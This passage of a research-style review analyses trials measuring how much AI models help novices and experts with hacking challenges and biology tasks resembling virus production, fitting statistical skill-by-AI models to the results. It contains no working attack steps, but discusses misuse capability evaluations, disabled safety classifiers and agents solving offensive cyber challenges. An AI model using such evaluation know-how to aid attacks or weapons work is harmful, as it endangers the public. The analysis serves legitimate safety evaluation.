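Tang and colleagues also recorded two kinds of skill that the RAND trial's groups don't separate. Before the contest, participants rated their security knowledge and reported how many security challenges they had solved with AI. Of those with little security knowledge but a lot of AI experience, 64% got intermediate or high scores. Of those with little of either, 85% solved at most one challenge. Two of the three people with good security knowledge but little AI experience also solved at most one.

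This looks like collaborative ability (κ) making up for a lack of unaided skill, but the measure of AI experience is a count of security challenges, so it partly measures security skill. The groups are tiny, and the percentages don't match the group sizes in the paper's participant table. Since everyone had the assistant, the contest can't show how much anyone gained from it.

The logs are more useful for explaining why γ could have either sign. Skill at steering the model pushes γ upwards. Skilled players got more from the AI because they could tell it what they had noticed, suggest where to look and pass on the relevant error messages. Weaker players often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. When that failed, some asked again, which worked 13% of the time, compared with 27% for novice AI users' tasks overall.

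However, the AI could teach beginners things that skilled players already knew. One participant with no experience in any area of the contest kept asking the assistant to explain concepts and finished with the second-highest score among the complete beginners. This participant reported solving several challenges they could not have solved without AI, and said the main difficulty was not knowing what to ask.

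Skilled players made little use of their ability to catch the AI's mistakes. Participants of all levels usually ran the AI's suggested commands immediately, typically replying with the output 23 seconds later. They rejected fewer than 1% of suggested commands after reviewing them. The earlier model, in which a user repairs the AI's flawed plan, assumed that skilled users would notice many of the flaws, but under time pressure the skilled players often let the AI choose the next step.

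### Opposite headlines from NeuroGrid

A much larger data set comes from NeuroGrid, a three-day contest run by the cyber security training company Hack The Box in November 2025. The analysis covers 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of 36 challenges. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reported the results as bad news for beginners, but Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that the AI advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams.

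The two articles used different measures. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* compares solve rates, meaning the share of teams that solved a challenge. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, 2.84 times in the top 25%, 2.3 times in the top 10% and 1.69 times in the top 5%. The AI teams' speed advantage, however, was larger among the top teams. They were 1.4 times as fast among all teams that solved a challenge, and 4.1 times as fast in the top 5%.

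The company's press release presents the speed figure as "4.1x more output", but the 4.1 comes from the median time teams took on the challenges they solved. Elite AI teams did not solve four times as many challenges. The best AI team solved 32, while the best human team solved all 36. The speed figures for weaker teams are inconsistent. The report describes AI teams as 43% faster across all solving teams, Help Net Security describes them as marginally slower, and the press release says lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower.

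The falling ratio of solve rates doesn't show that γ is negative, because a constant shift in log odds produces the same pattern. Suppose AI multiplies everyone's odds of success by 4, which adds 1.39 to their log odds. A weak team that would solve 8% of challenges then solves 26%, about 3.2 times as many. A strong team goes from 46% to 77%, about 1.7 times as many.

NeuroGrid's figures are roughly consistent with this. On the "very easy" challenges, 42.6% of AI teams and 19.1% of human-only teams succeeded, a difference of 1.15 log odds. On the "easy" ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%, a difference of 1.39. The ratio of the two success rates rises from 2.2 to 3.4, mostly because fewer human-only teams solved the harder set.

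The elite teams' advantage in log odds may be no smaller. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an AI system that came fifth and found 84% of the "flags", the hidden strings of text that prove a challenge is solved. If the top AI teams solved about 85% of challenges, a ratio of 1.69 would put the top human teams at about 50%, a difference of 1.7 log odds. That estimate is rough and probably somewhat high, because Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which gives a lot of weight to challenges that few humans solved. For example, if 40% of AI teams and 20% of human teams solve one challenge, and 3% of AI teams and 0.5% of human teams solve another, the ratios are 2 and 6. Their average is 4, although the average AI team solves only about twice as many challenges as the average human team.

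### Why NeuroGrid can't measure uplift

The AI teams and the human-only teams were different people who had chosen to enter different contests, but all of these comparisons treat the AI teams as human-only teams with AI added. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes the human-only version as a separate event and reports competing in it alone. On the AI side, 0ca had to connect an agent to the contest's software and divided the challenges among six computers at the start, so 0ca is unlikely to be a beginner at computing.

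Self-selection can make AI's apparent advantage shrink as team skill rises, even if AI has no effect. Suppose half of the human-only teams are weak and solve 5% of challenges, while the other half are strong and solve 50%. Only strong teams enter the AI contest, and they also solve 50%. Overall, the AI teams solve 1.8 times as many challenges as the human-only teams, which average 27.5%. The advantage disappears when the best teams on each side are compared, and an analyst could easily mistake this pattern for skill levelling.

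Hack The Box's later data suggest that AI users do tend to be stronger. *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 54 teams registered an AI agent in the company's 2026 contest for company teams, including 17 of the top 25 teams but only 16 of the next 75. The agents may have helped those teams reach the top, and Hack The Box acknowledges that the association doesn't establish cause. But agents produced only 4.2% of all submitted solutions, so stronger teams were probably also quicker to adopt them.

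Another problem with the NeuroGrid comparison is that some "AI-augmented" teams involved very little human work. 0ca reports solving no challenges manually and mainly launching the agents and encouraging them when they gave up, though five solutions came from a more interactive approach. 0ca's fifth-placed entry would fall within the top 5%, which is only six of the 120 teams. The elite comparison may therefore be closer to AI alone against skilled humans than to skilled humans with and without AI. Human-only entrants may also have used AI privately. Hack The Box's contests forbid this by default, but its *MCP Server options for admins* acknowledges that some players already use AI models.

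The company also has a commercial interest in how people read the results. Hack The Box sells training, and its report concludes that employers should buy AI tools and train staff to use them. That doesn't make the solve rates wrong, but the report gives no confidence intervals and calls the contest a "controlled comparison" even though nobody randomly assigned teams to the AI side.

### Novices with AI-written code

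*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied only novices. A "script kiddie" is a low-skilled attacker who relies on code written by others. The 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight offensive tasks, some with code from mid-2025 AI models and some with only the internet. Experts had checked that the steps in each task were feasible.

On average, people with the AI's code got 0.88 steps further (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71), and they completed more steps on seven of the eight tasks. Che and colleagues also compared the two groups task by task and combined the results. By that measure, a randomly chosen participant with the code had a 59% chance of getting further than one without it, where 50% would mean no effect. This second result was not significant (interval 46% to 72%), partly because the analysis had only eight tasks.

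Counting steps can detect help that completion rates miss. A novice who gets two steps into an attack instead of one has made progress, but a trial that scores only complete attacks records a failure either way. The result therefore fits RAND's finding that AI helped novices most at the beginning. Converting the result into a shift in log odds of success would require knowing how hard the remaining steps are.

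The study's evidence on skill levelling comes from people who completed tasks both with and without the code. On average, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers. This suggests a negative γ within the range of novice skill, but chance could explain much of the narrowing. Participants averaged fewer than three attempts each, so their scores in each setting rest on one or two tasks. If half the variation in such scores is luck, the gap between low and high scorers will shrink by about half on their next task, with or without AI. Top performers may also have had fewer steps left to gain. A fair test would rank people by a separate set of tasks before the experiment.

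### The sign of γ

Together, the three sources favour a zero or mildly negative γ for people below expert level. Only RAND's estimate compares randomly assigned people at two levels of skill. It suggests a negative γ unless nearly all the technical participants could complete the easiest chain unaided, but its uncertainty easily includes zero. The novice results in *Script Kiddie Uplift* also suggest a negative γ, but that evidence is even weaker. NeuroGrid provides almost no evidence about the sign of γ, because a constant shift or self-selection could explain its falling ratios.

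None of the three gives good evidence for a positive γ in completing attacks. The closest evidence is the elite teams' advantage in speed, which could matter a great deal to a professional group that already knows how to succeed. But the joint model predicts whether someone succeeds, so a gain in speed matters only if time would otherwise run out or working faster allows more attempts.

The remaining uncertainty about γ greatly affects forecasts for novices. Suppose a technical user has a 50% chance of completing some attack, and AI adds 0.5 to that user's log odds. A novice three units less skilled would succeed 4.7% of the time unaided. Under three values of γ that are compatible with RAND's results, AI would raise the novice's chance to 6% (γ = +0.1), 8% (γ = 0) or 27% (γ = −0.5).

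## Biology trials: written tasks and laboratory work

The joint response model gives each user one skill, h, and each AI model one ability, a. This assumption fits biology less well than hacking, because a biologist has to know what to do and then do it by hand. If it held, an AI model should raise novices' log odds of success by about as much in the laboratory as on written biology questions. Two studies from February 2026 allow a rough check, because novices in both used much the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The gain was large in the written study but small and uncertain in the laboratory study.

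### Written questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of biology tasks. The study came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions, switching between the two conditions from task to task. Another 47 people, who could program, did longer coding tasks, typically one each. Time limits ran from 1.5 to 13 hours.

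Zhang and colleagues found that novices' accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, about three and a half times as high. They report this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. It corresponds to a shift in log odds of 1.43 (0.97 to 1.93), close to the 1.55 that the UK AI Security Institute found when non-experts wrote virology protocols.

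Novices with AI scored higher than those without it on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the eighth, a long virology design task, novices with AI scored 53% and those without it scored 58%. The researchers had given participants the key scientific paper for that task, so much of AI's value on the other tasks may have come from finding the right information.

The models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, on which novices with AI scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants found some of these questions posted online in full, which might explain the difference.

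These participants were beginners in biology but not necessarily in using AI. Some had tested language models or written prompts before, so their collaborative ability, κ, was probably above average. On most of the tests, they still got worse results from the models than a single standard prompt produced.

Safeguards seem to have made little difference. The notes of about 90% of participants with AI showed no sign of trouble with safeguards, whereas half of those with AI in RAND's cyber trial had a request refused. Notes are a weaker record than chat logs, but the shift of 1.43 would probably have been about the same if the models had had no safeguards.

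### The missing experts

Zhang and colleagues fill more of the joint design than most misuse studies do, but they leave one important cell empty:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | All eight benchmarks | All eight benchmarks |
| Experts | Four benchmarks | No data |
| AI alone | – | Most benchmarks |

Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that have expert scores. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and novices had up to an hour and a half on the same tests. No expert used AI, so the result can't be used to estimate the skill-by-access interaction, γ, which measures whether experts gain more or less from AI than novices.

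The table below shows how much depends on the missing cell. The first three columns of figures give published scores on two tests of practical knowledge about viruses and other pathogens. The last three give illustrative predictions for experts with AI, calculated by treating scores as chances of success.

| Test | Novices without AI | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Experts with AI, γ = 0 | Experts with AI, γ = −0.3 | Experts with AI, γ = −1 |
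|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% | 67% | 55% | 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% | 73% | 64% | 41% |

The published scores fit γ = −1 and γ = 0 equally well. If γ is −1, expertise gives no advantage on these questions to people using AI, whereas if γ is 0, experts with AI would far outperform everyone else in the study.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a statistical model that could use expert data if someone collected it. It has a term for each participant (user skill), a term for each question (difficulty with its sign reversed) and, optionally, a separate AI effect for each participant (the personal term δ). They describe it for analyzing participants' written notes, such as whether a person reported correcting a major error. It would be most of a joint response model if it were fitted to right and wrong answers instead,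 although ten people are too few to show how much δ varies.

OpenAI's earlier trial, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), included both 50 biology experts and 50 students, and gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. On written answers graded out of ten, AI access raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. These gains were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided at most a mild uplift.

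The experts gained more than the students, but this is weak evidence that AI widened the gap between them. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards than the students' version, so the trial can't separate the effect of skill from the effect of the model. The 0.63-point difference between the two gains could also easily be chance, since its standard error would be 0.8 points if individual scores had a standard deviation of 2 points. Marks out of ten don't convert directly to log odds of success.

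In 2026 Anthropic tested biologists with PhDs on written virology planning, with and without AI, and found that access to AI helped them. This result isn't enough to estimate γ, which would also require data from novices who attempted the same task with the same model.

### Plans graded by experts

A written plan is closer to what an attacker needs than a multiple-choice answer is. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, asked 527 novices to plan chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks using either public tools or an unreleased Amazon model. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which a participant had used. The study found no material uplift in biology; only the radiological plans met its criteria for that. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model.

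"No material uplift" allows for some uplift. A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, covered at least 10% of the grading scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with AI and when they used AI to revise an existing plan. Even if AI truly improved some grade by exactly 10% of the scale, the estimate would fall below the threshold in about half of such studies.

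In biology, 45 people planned without AI and revised their plans with it on a second day, 45 planned only without AI, and 49 planned only with AI. Estimating how gains vary between individuals requires data from the same people under both conditions, which the first group provides. However, nobody revised a plan without AI, so the effect of AI on revisions cannot be separated from the effect of four extra hours and a second look.

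Gupta and colleagues use Wilcoxon tests to test whether one group's grades tend to rank above another's. These tests are robust, but they estimate neither user skill nor task difficulty, so they cannot predict results for a different user or task. Several graders marked each stage of each person's plan, so the data could support a much fuller analysis with the many-facet Rasch model, which is designed for grades that vary by person, stage and grader.

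Such a model would need a term for the graders, because they disagreed. Technical specialists gave the AI-assisted biology plans an average 7% chance of working as far as delivery, while specialists in terrorism and security gave them 25%. This gap is 1.5 in log odds, as large as the effect of AI in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Gupta and colleagues excluded skilled users. They argue that including people who are already capable would inflate the measured effect, and that safety policies mostly address whether AI enables people who posed no threat before. The first argument is weak, because a control group of equally skilled people without AI would remove the effect of existing capability. The second is reasonable, but excluding skilled users leaves γ unknown, and the people who gain the most percentage points are often those who could already almost do the task.

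The study also tested only one model, so it can't show how uplift grows with model ability. Gupta and colleagues list an earlier trial, from 2025, in which Anthropic compared two models on written biology tasks. The uplift ratio was 2.53 with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that the return to model ability, λ, is positive, but each condition had only eight to ten people.

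### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the largest laboratory trial so far, which ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly gave about half of them access to AI as well as the internet. The participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless, and the tasks didn't connect into a single working process.

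Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. Those with AI could use any current model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the safety classifiers turned off. Staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

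The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table gives the success rates for each task, derived from the published differences and ratios. The last two columns are new calculations, and the final one shows what would have happened if AI had shifted log odds by 1.43, as it did on the written tasks.

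| Task | Internet only | With AI | Shift in log odds (95% interval) | With AI, if the shift were 1.43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 77.6% | 81.8% | 0.26 (−0.5 to 1.1) | 94% |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 0.58 (−0.1 to 1.2) | 84% |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | −0.20 (−1.0 to 0.6) | 48% |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 0.50 (−0.4 to 1.4) | 36% |
| RNA quantification | 6.6% | 10.4% | 0.50 (−0.7 to 1.7) | 23% |
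| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −0.25 (−1.6 to 1.1) | 23% |

Success rates with AI were lower than predicted on every task, with the largest gap on cloning. Chance can explain some of the shortfall, since the trial was small and the shift on written tasks could be as low as 0.97. But even with a shift of 0.97, 37% of people would have completed the cloning task, and only 16% did.

The two studies also had different kinds of participants. Most participants in the laboratory study were undergraduates with four hours of general training in using AI, whereas some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had tested models before. A difference in κ could therefore explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

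Cell culture showed the clearest benefit from AI. The one-sided P value was 0.059 for everyone in the trial and 0.025 for the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions. Among those 128, 80% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it. People with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

AI seems to have helped people get started and make partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the AI group for 21 of them. That count exaggerates the evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. A model of how far each person got put the probability that AI helped at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. The model assumed AI shifts the log odds equally at every step within a task, so it can't test whether AI helps more with early steps, as AI seemed to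 in RAND's cyber trial.

Other trials provide little laboratory evidence. In a 2025 pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, five people worked with AI and five without it. Gupta and colleagues say the results leaned towards the AI group but were too few for a reliable comparison.

### The trial's statistical model as an IRT model

Because few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one analysis, which they chose after seeing the results. They describe the model in words. Written as an equation, it is probably

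log odds of success for person i on task j = αⱼ + βⱼAᵢ + uᵢ

where Aᵢ is 1 for people with AI and 0 for everyone else. This is a Rasch model with an added effect of AI access that can differ between tasks:

| Term | Meaning in the trial | Counterpart in the joint model |
|---|---|---|
| uᵢ | How much better or worse person i does than average, across all tasks | User skill, h |
| αⱼ | Log odds that an average person completes task j without AI | Difficulty with its sign reversed, −b |
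| βⱼ | Shift from AI access on task j | g + λa, with a separate value for each task |

The model is hierarchical, so it applies partial pooling to the five values of α and to the five values of β.

This model lacks several terms of a joint response model. It has no γ, so it assumes that AI shifts everyone's log odds equally on a given task. It has no λ because people could choose among many AI models, some of which came out during the trial. It also can't separate the personal term δ from skill, because each person worked either with AI or without it. If someone in the AI group did well, they may have been good at laboratory work or good at using AI, and uᵢ covers both.

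Adding a skill term for each person greatly improved the model's predictions, raising expected log predictive density by 53.7. Riedl and Rosas report a similar improvement, 50.9, from adding a second ability to the ChatBench model. This suggests that some people are consistently better than others across laboratory tasks, so a single h describes at least part of the results.

But people can fail several tasks together for reasons other than low skill. Of the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions, only 4 succeeded at cell culture, compared with 91 of the other 128. The model treats dropping out as low skill. Among the people who stayed, the skill term still improved the predictions by 36.2. Part of that improvement may come from the trial's rule that nobody could attempt virus production without first succeeding at cell culture.

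For a typical task of this kind, the model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of people would succeed without AI, 14.2% would succeed with it, a shift of 0.40 in log odds (−0.33 to 1.16). The same ratio implies a shift of 0.90 for a task that half of people can do without AI. It can't apply to micropipetting, where it would predict a success rate of 110%. For a joint model, it is therefore better to take the shifts in log odds from the fitted model than to convert the average ratio.

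Pooling also greatly changes the result for the core sequence. Slightly fewer people completed it with AI than without, a ratio of 0.79, but the pooled estimate is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35) because AI appeared to help on most of the individual tasks. Pooling is a sensible use of sparse data if AI helps by a similar amount on each task. Cloning may well be different, in which case the pooled estimate overstates the effect of those AI models.

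The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40% with it. At the actual completion rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 and about a 73% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 is a shift of 0.69 in log-odds, which is larger than the estimate for a typical task. So the lack of a significant result is reasonable evidence against an effect as large as the one on written questions, but not against a modest one.

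### Did more skilled novices gain more?

Hong and colleagues tested whether prior biology experience, reasoning ability or prior experience with AI changed the effect of AI, and none made a detectable difference. They used only the cell culture task for this analysis because too few people completed the later tasks.

Their reasoning test gives a rough estimate of γ. Among people without AI, each standard deviation of reasoning score added 0.67 to the log odds of success. With AI, it added 0.06 less. Dividing the second number by the first gives a γ of about −0.1. Even treating the 0.67 as exact, the interval runs from about −1.4 to +1.2, so the data are compatible both with AI making reasoning ability irrelevant and with AI doubling its importance.

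The results for biology experience are even less useful. Experience didn't predict success at cell culture, with an odds ratio of 1.02 per standard deviation. Most participants scored between 0 and 10 on a 30-point questionnaire, and the trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so it can't show how much AI would help a trained technician.

People with more AI experience gained slightly less, if anything, although a difference that size could easily be due to chance. Heavier use of AI didn't clearly predict success. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between using AI more and doing better. However, people who are stuck have more reason to ask questions, which would hide a benefit from heavier use.

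In a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the trial calls for researchers to start piloting trials with experts. The co-author puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says most of it was fixed, so adding another AI model would be straightforward. This is encouraging for estimating λ, but comparing models would still require enough people using each one.

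### Clumsy hands, weak prompts or wrong advice

There are three main explanations for the small gain in the laboratory. Novices may have lacked manual skills that text can't teach, they may have used the models badly, or the models may have given them wrong advice. Better models would fix the wrong advice and might compensate for weak prompts, but they would do little for poor manual skills unless they could also coach technique.

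Hong and colleagues give some support to the first explanation. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to handle equipment. But cell culture depends heavily on careful technique and judging cells by eye, and more than half of the internet-only group managed it. AI also helped more clearly with cell culture than with cloning, where people had to analyse DNA sequences before starting any manual work. If manual skill were the only barrier, AI should have helped with that analysis, yet people with and without AI requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

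Many participants also appear not to have used the models fully. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have examined pictures of their equipment or cells. The METR post points out that trials like this one measure a model's ability together with people's ability to use it. In the joint model, a low κ could make the measured uplift small even if a is high.

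*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026), a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, tested the explanations with the trial's own records. It focused on the cloning task. To succeed, people had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them, then join them in the laboratory. AI should have been particularly useful for making these choices, because they required only a computer.

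According to the original coding, 60 of the 77 people with AI requested materials and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so the laboratory work looked like the main obstacle. But many people had requested several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones among them. When Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had actually used in their last attempt, the picture changed:

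| Stage reached by people with AI | Number | Share of those at the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right DNA and method | 29 | 48% |
| Succeeded in the laboratory | 12 | 41% |

Under the original coding, 21% of people with the right materials succeeded, half the rate in the new analysis. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave incorrect advice and conclude that these mistakes may partly explain the trial's low uplift.

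Manual skill still matters under the new figures. More people failed at the choice (31) than in the laboratory (17), but only because the choice came first. Someone who reached either stage had slightly less than an even chance of passing it. If everyone who requested materials had made the right choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 people would have completed the task, more than double the actual 12. If the choices had stayed the same but everyone's laboratory work had been perfect, 29 would have completed it.

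The figure of 25 is probably too high, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge when they say the rate could be "as high as" 41%. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. A wrong choice isn't always caused by the model, since a user can ignore good advice or leave out information. The AI group's figures alone don't show whether people with only the internet chose better or worse.

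The effects of weak prompts and wrong advice are also hard to separate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much worse than 2026 models do, and that newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants. If a better model gives a beginner's vague question the same answer as an expert's precise one, skill at prompting will matter less. Improvements in model ability could therefore help novices a lot with this part of the task, and the small effect from 2025 is a poor guide to the effect of current models.

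### Separate numbers for knowledge and manual work

The both-needed rule, which multiplies the chance of having the right knowledge by the chance of managing the manual work, can partly reconcile the written and laboratory results. Suppose that after eight weeks of searching the internet, 60% of novices would know enough to do a task, and half of those could manage the manual work. The success rate is then 30%. If AI raises the log odds of knowing enough by 1.43, the same shift as on the written questions, 86% know enough and the success rate rises to 43%. The ratio of success rates is 1.44, almost the same as the trial's estimate of 1.42, and the log odds of success on the whole task rise by only 0.57.

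In this illustration, AI helps equally with knowledge in both settings. The effect looks smaller in the laboratory because people there had weeks to find the same information without AI, and because AI did not improve their manual skills. Most people had less than two hours for each written question, so novices without AI had more to gain from it.

The same explanation doesn't work for cloning. Among people with AI who requested materials, 48% used the right DNA and method. If AI had shifted the log odds of doing so by 1.43, only about 18% of similar people without AI would have made the right choice. But 18% of the whole internet-only group completed the task, so everyone who made the right choice would also have had to succeed in the laboratory. AI is much more likely to have helped less with this choice than with the written questions, or not to have helped at all.

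A model that covers both written and laboratory tasks therefore needs at least two skills for each user, one for knowledge and one for manual work. It also needs a separate AI difficulty, b_AI, for each part of a task, because the AI models of 2025 could answer hard virology questions and still choose the wrong DNA. Neither study gave the same people both written and laboratory tasks, so nobody knows how strongly the two skills are correlated. If the correlation is weak, a group recruited for low scores on written biology would still include some people who are very good at manual work, and they would gain the most from an AI that supplied the knowledge.

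## When the model can do the task without a skilled user

In most of the trials so far, chatbots gave advice that a person then had to carry out. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act for itself, such as by running commands on a computer and reading the results. If an agent can complete a task from a simple instruction, the user's skill may no longer help to predict success. A joint response model fitted to chatbot trials would miss this change, because under the additive rule one more unit of user skill always raises the log odds of success by one, however able the AI is.

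### A weight on skill that can fall to zero

With a skill-by-access interaction, the rule multiplies user skill by 1 + γ. The values of γ that seemed compatible with RAND's cyber trial ran from about −0.5 to +0.1, which puts the weight on skill between 0.5 and 1.1. If an agent does everything, the weight is 0 and γ is −1. No single γ can describe both situations, so the weight has to depend on how good the model is at the task. One way to write this is

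log odds with AI = ω(h − b + g + λa) + (1 − ω)L

Here L is the log odds that the agent succeeds in the AI-alone condition, and ω is the weight on the assisted person's own work. With a weak model, ω is close to 1, which gives the additive rule. ω falls towards 0 as the model's ability, a, rises above the task's difficulty for AI, b_AI. A simple choice is to set ω to the agent's failure rate when it works alone. Nobody appears to have estimated how ω actually changes with a − b_AI.

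Another way is to treat the results as a mixture of delegated and assisted work:

chance with AI = d × p_AI + (1 − d) × p_assisted

Here d is the share of attempts in which the user hands over the whole task, and p_assisted comes from the additive rule. The gap in success rates between novices and experts is proportional to 1 − d, so it shrinks as d rises. Even without a new model, d can rise because people get used to delegating. In the university hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied, most participants had expected to work by trial and error, but the most common pattern in the chat logs was to delegate the whole challenge.

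A user might also try the agent first, then do the task with the model's help if the agent fails. The either-suffices rule covers this case, with the agent and the assisted user as the two partners.

The table compares these rules for two invented users, a novice (h = −3) and an expert (h = 2), on a task with b = 0. Chatbot help adds 1.5 to their log odds, except under the additive rule, where the shift is large enough for the novice to match the agent.

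| Rule | Novice, agent alone at 50% | Expert, agent alone at 50% | Novice, agent alone at 95% | Expert, agent alone at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 50% | 99% | 95% | over 99% |
| Falling weight | 32% | 85% | 94% | 95% |
| Everything delegated (d = 1) | 50% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Agent first, then assisted work | 59% | 99% | 96% | over 99% |

When the agent succeeds 95% of the time, the novice's and the expert's success rates are within about five points of each other under every rule, including the additive one. So equal success rates near 100% don't show that skill has stopped mattering. The rules differ much more when the agent succeeds half the time. An expert who would succeed 88% of the time unaided would do worse by delegating everything to such an agent, so d probably depends on skill too.

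### RAND's retest

In June 2026, Sperisen and colleagues reported that RAND had given the challenges from its human trial to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the model charges totaled less than $20. The prompts were straightforward and contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened only minimally, to work around hung processes. People in the human trial had eight hours and the chatbots of 2025, and almost none completed the harder chains.

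Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve these challenges. This is plausible, but RAND's own researchers ran the retest, and no novices took part. Even if researchers leave all their expertise out of a prompt, knowing what a challenge involves can help them avoid misleading details that a beginner might include. There is very little direct evidence on beginners using agents. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed only one person, a skilled IT professional who was new to hacking contests and used an agent framework.

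The runs were also not fully independent. In one case, a model found and built on progress that a different model had left on the target system, which saved time and money. This is worrying for anyone who has only partly cleaned up after an attack, but it also means the second model's result overstates what it could do on a fresh target.

### What a model fitted to the trial would have predicted

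With the shift of 0.9 log odds from the earlier calculation, the additive rule predicts that 1.1% of novices will complete a harder chain using 2025 chatbots. An analyst who expected the 2026 models to double the shift would have predicted 2.7%, or 6.4% if they expected it to triple. A success rate of 90% requires a shift of 7.6, more than eight times the one in the trial. Adding γ doesn't help, because it lets the shift vary between users but not between chains.

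The both-needed rule could have misled an analyst even more, by suggesting that the harder chains required some human skill that AI could not replace. The either-suffices rule would have given roughly the right answer, but only if the analyst had used the new agent's own success rate. Adding any number of participants to the chatbot trial could not have provided that rate, which the retest measured for under $20.

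The retest doesn't prove that the weight on skill fell, because solving every challenge is as consistent with a very large shift for everyone as it is with full delegation. But both explanations give nearly the same forecast of whether a novice could now complete these challenges.

### A better model or a better tool

RAND's human trial used 2025 models through a chat window, and its retest used 2026 models in an agent. To separate the effect of the newer models from the effect of switching from chat to an agent, researchers would also need results from people using the 2026 models by chat and from agents running the 2025 models.

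Other tests give a rough idea of each effect. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the same simulated networks. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens (pieces of text the model reads and writes), the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o to 9.8 with Opus 4.6. Most of that gain presumably comes from the models. Opus 4.6, one of the two models in RAND's retest, could finish all of RAND's challenges but completed less than a third of this attack on average. For the same model, the weight on skill can therefore be close to zero on one set of tasks and well above zero on another.

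Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and AISI notes that the operator needs no particular technical sophistication to do this. A joint model for agents may therefore need a term for the user's budget, which could predict success better than the user's skill does.

Tang and colleagues ran four agents on the 17 challenges from their contest. They tested each agent with the three Claude models that participants could use through a chat assistant. RAND's human trial also included one of these models, Opus 4.1. Each agent had up to three attempts per challenge. The table shows how many challenges each agent solved.

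| Agent | Haiku 3.5 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary security assistant | 3 | 10 | 12 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| NYU agent | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Cybench agent | 1 | 2 | 3 |

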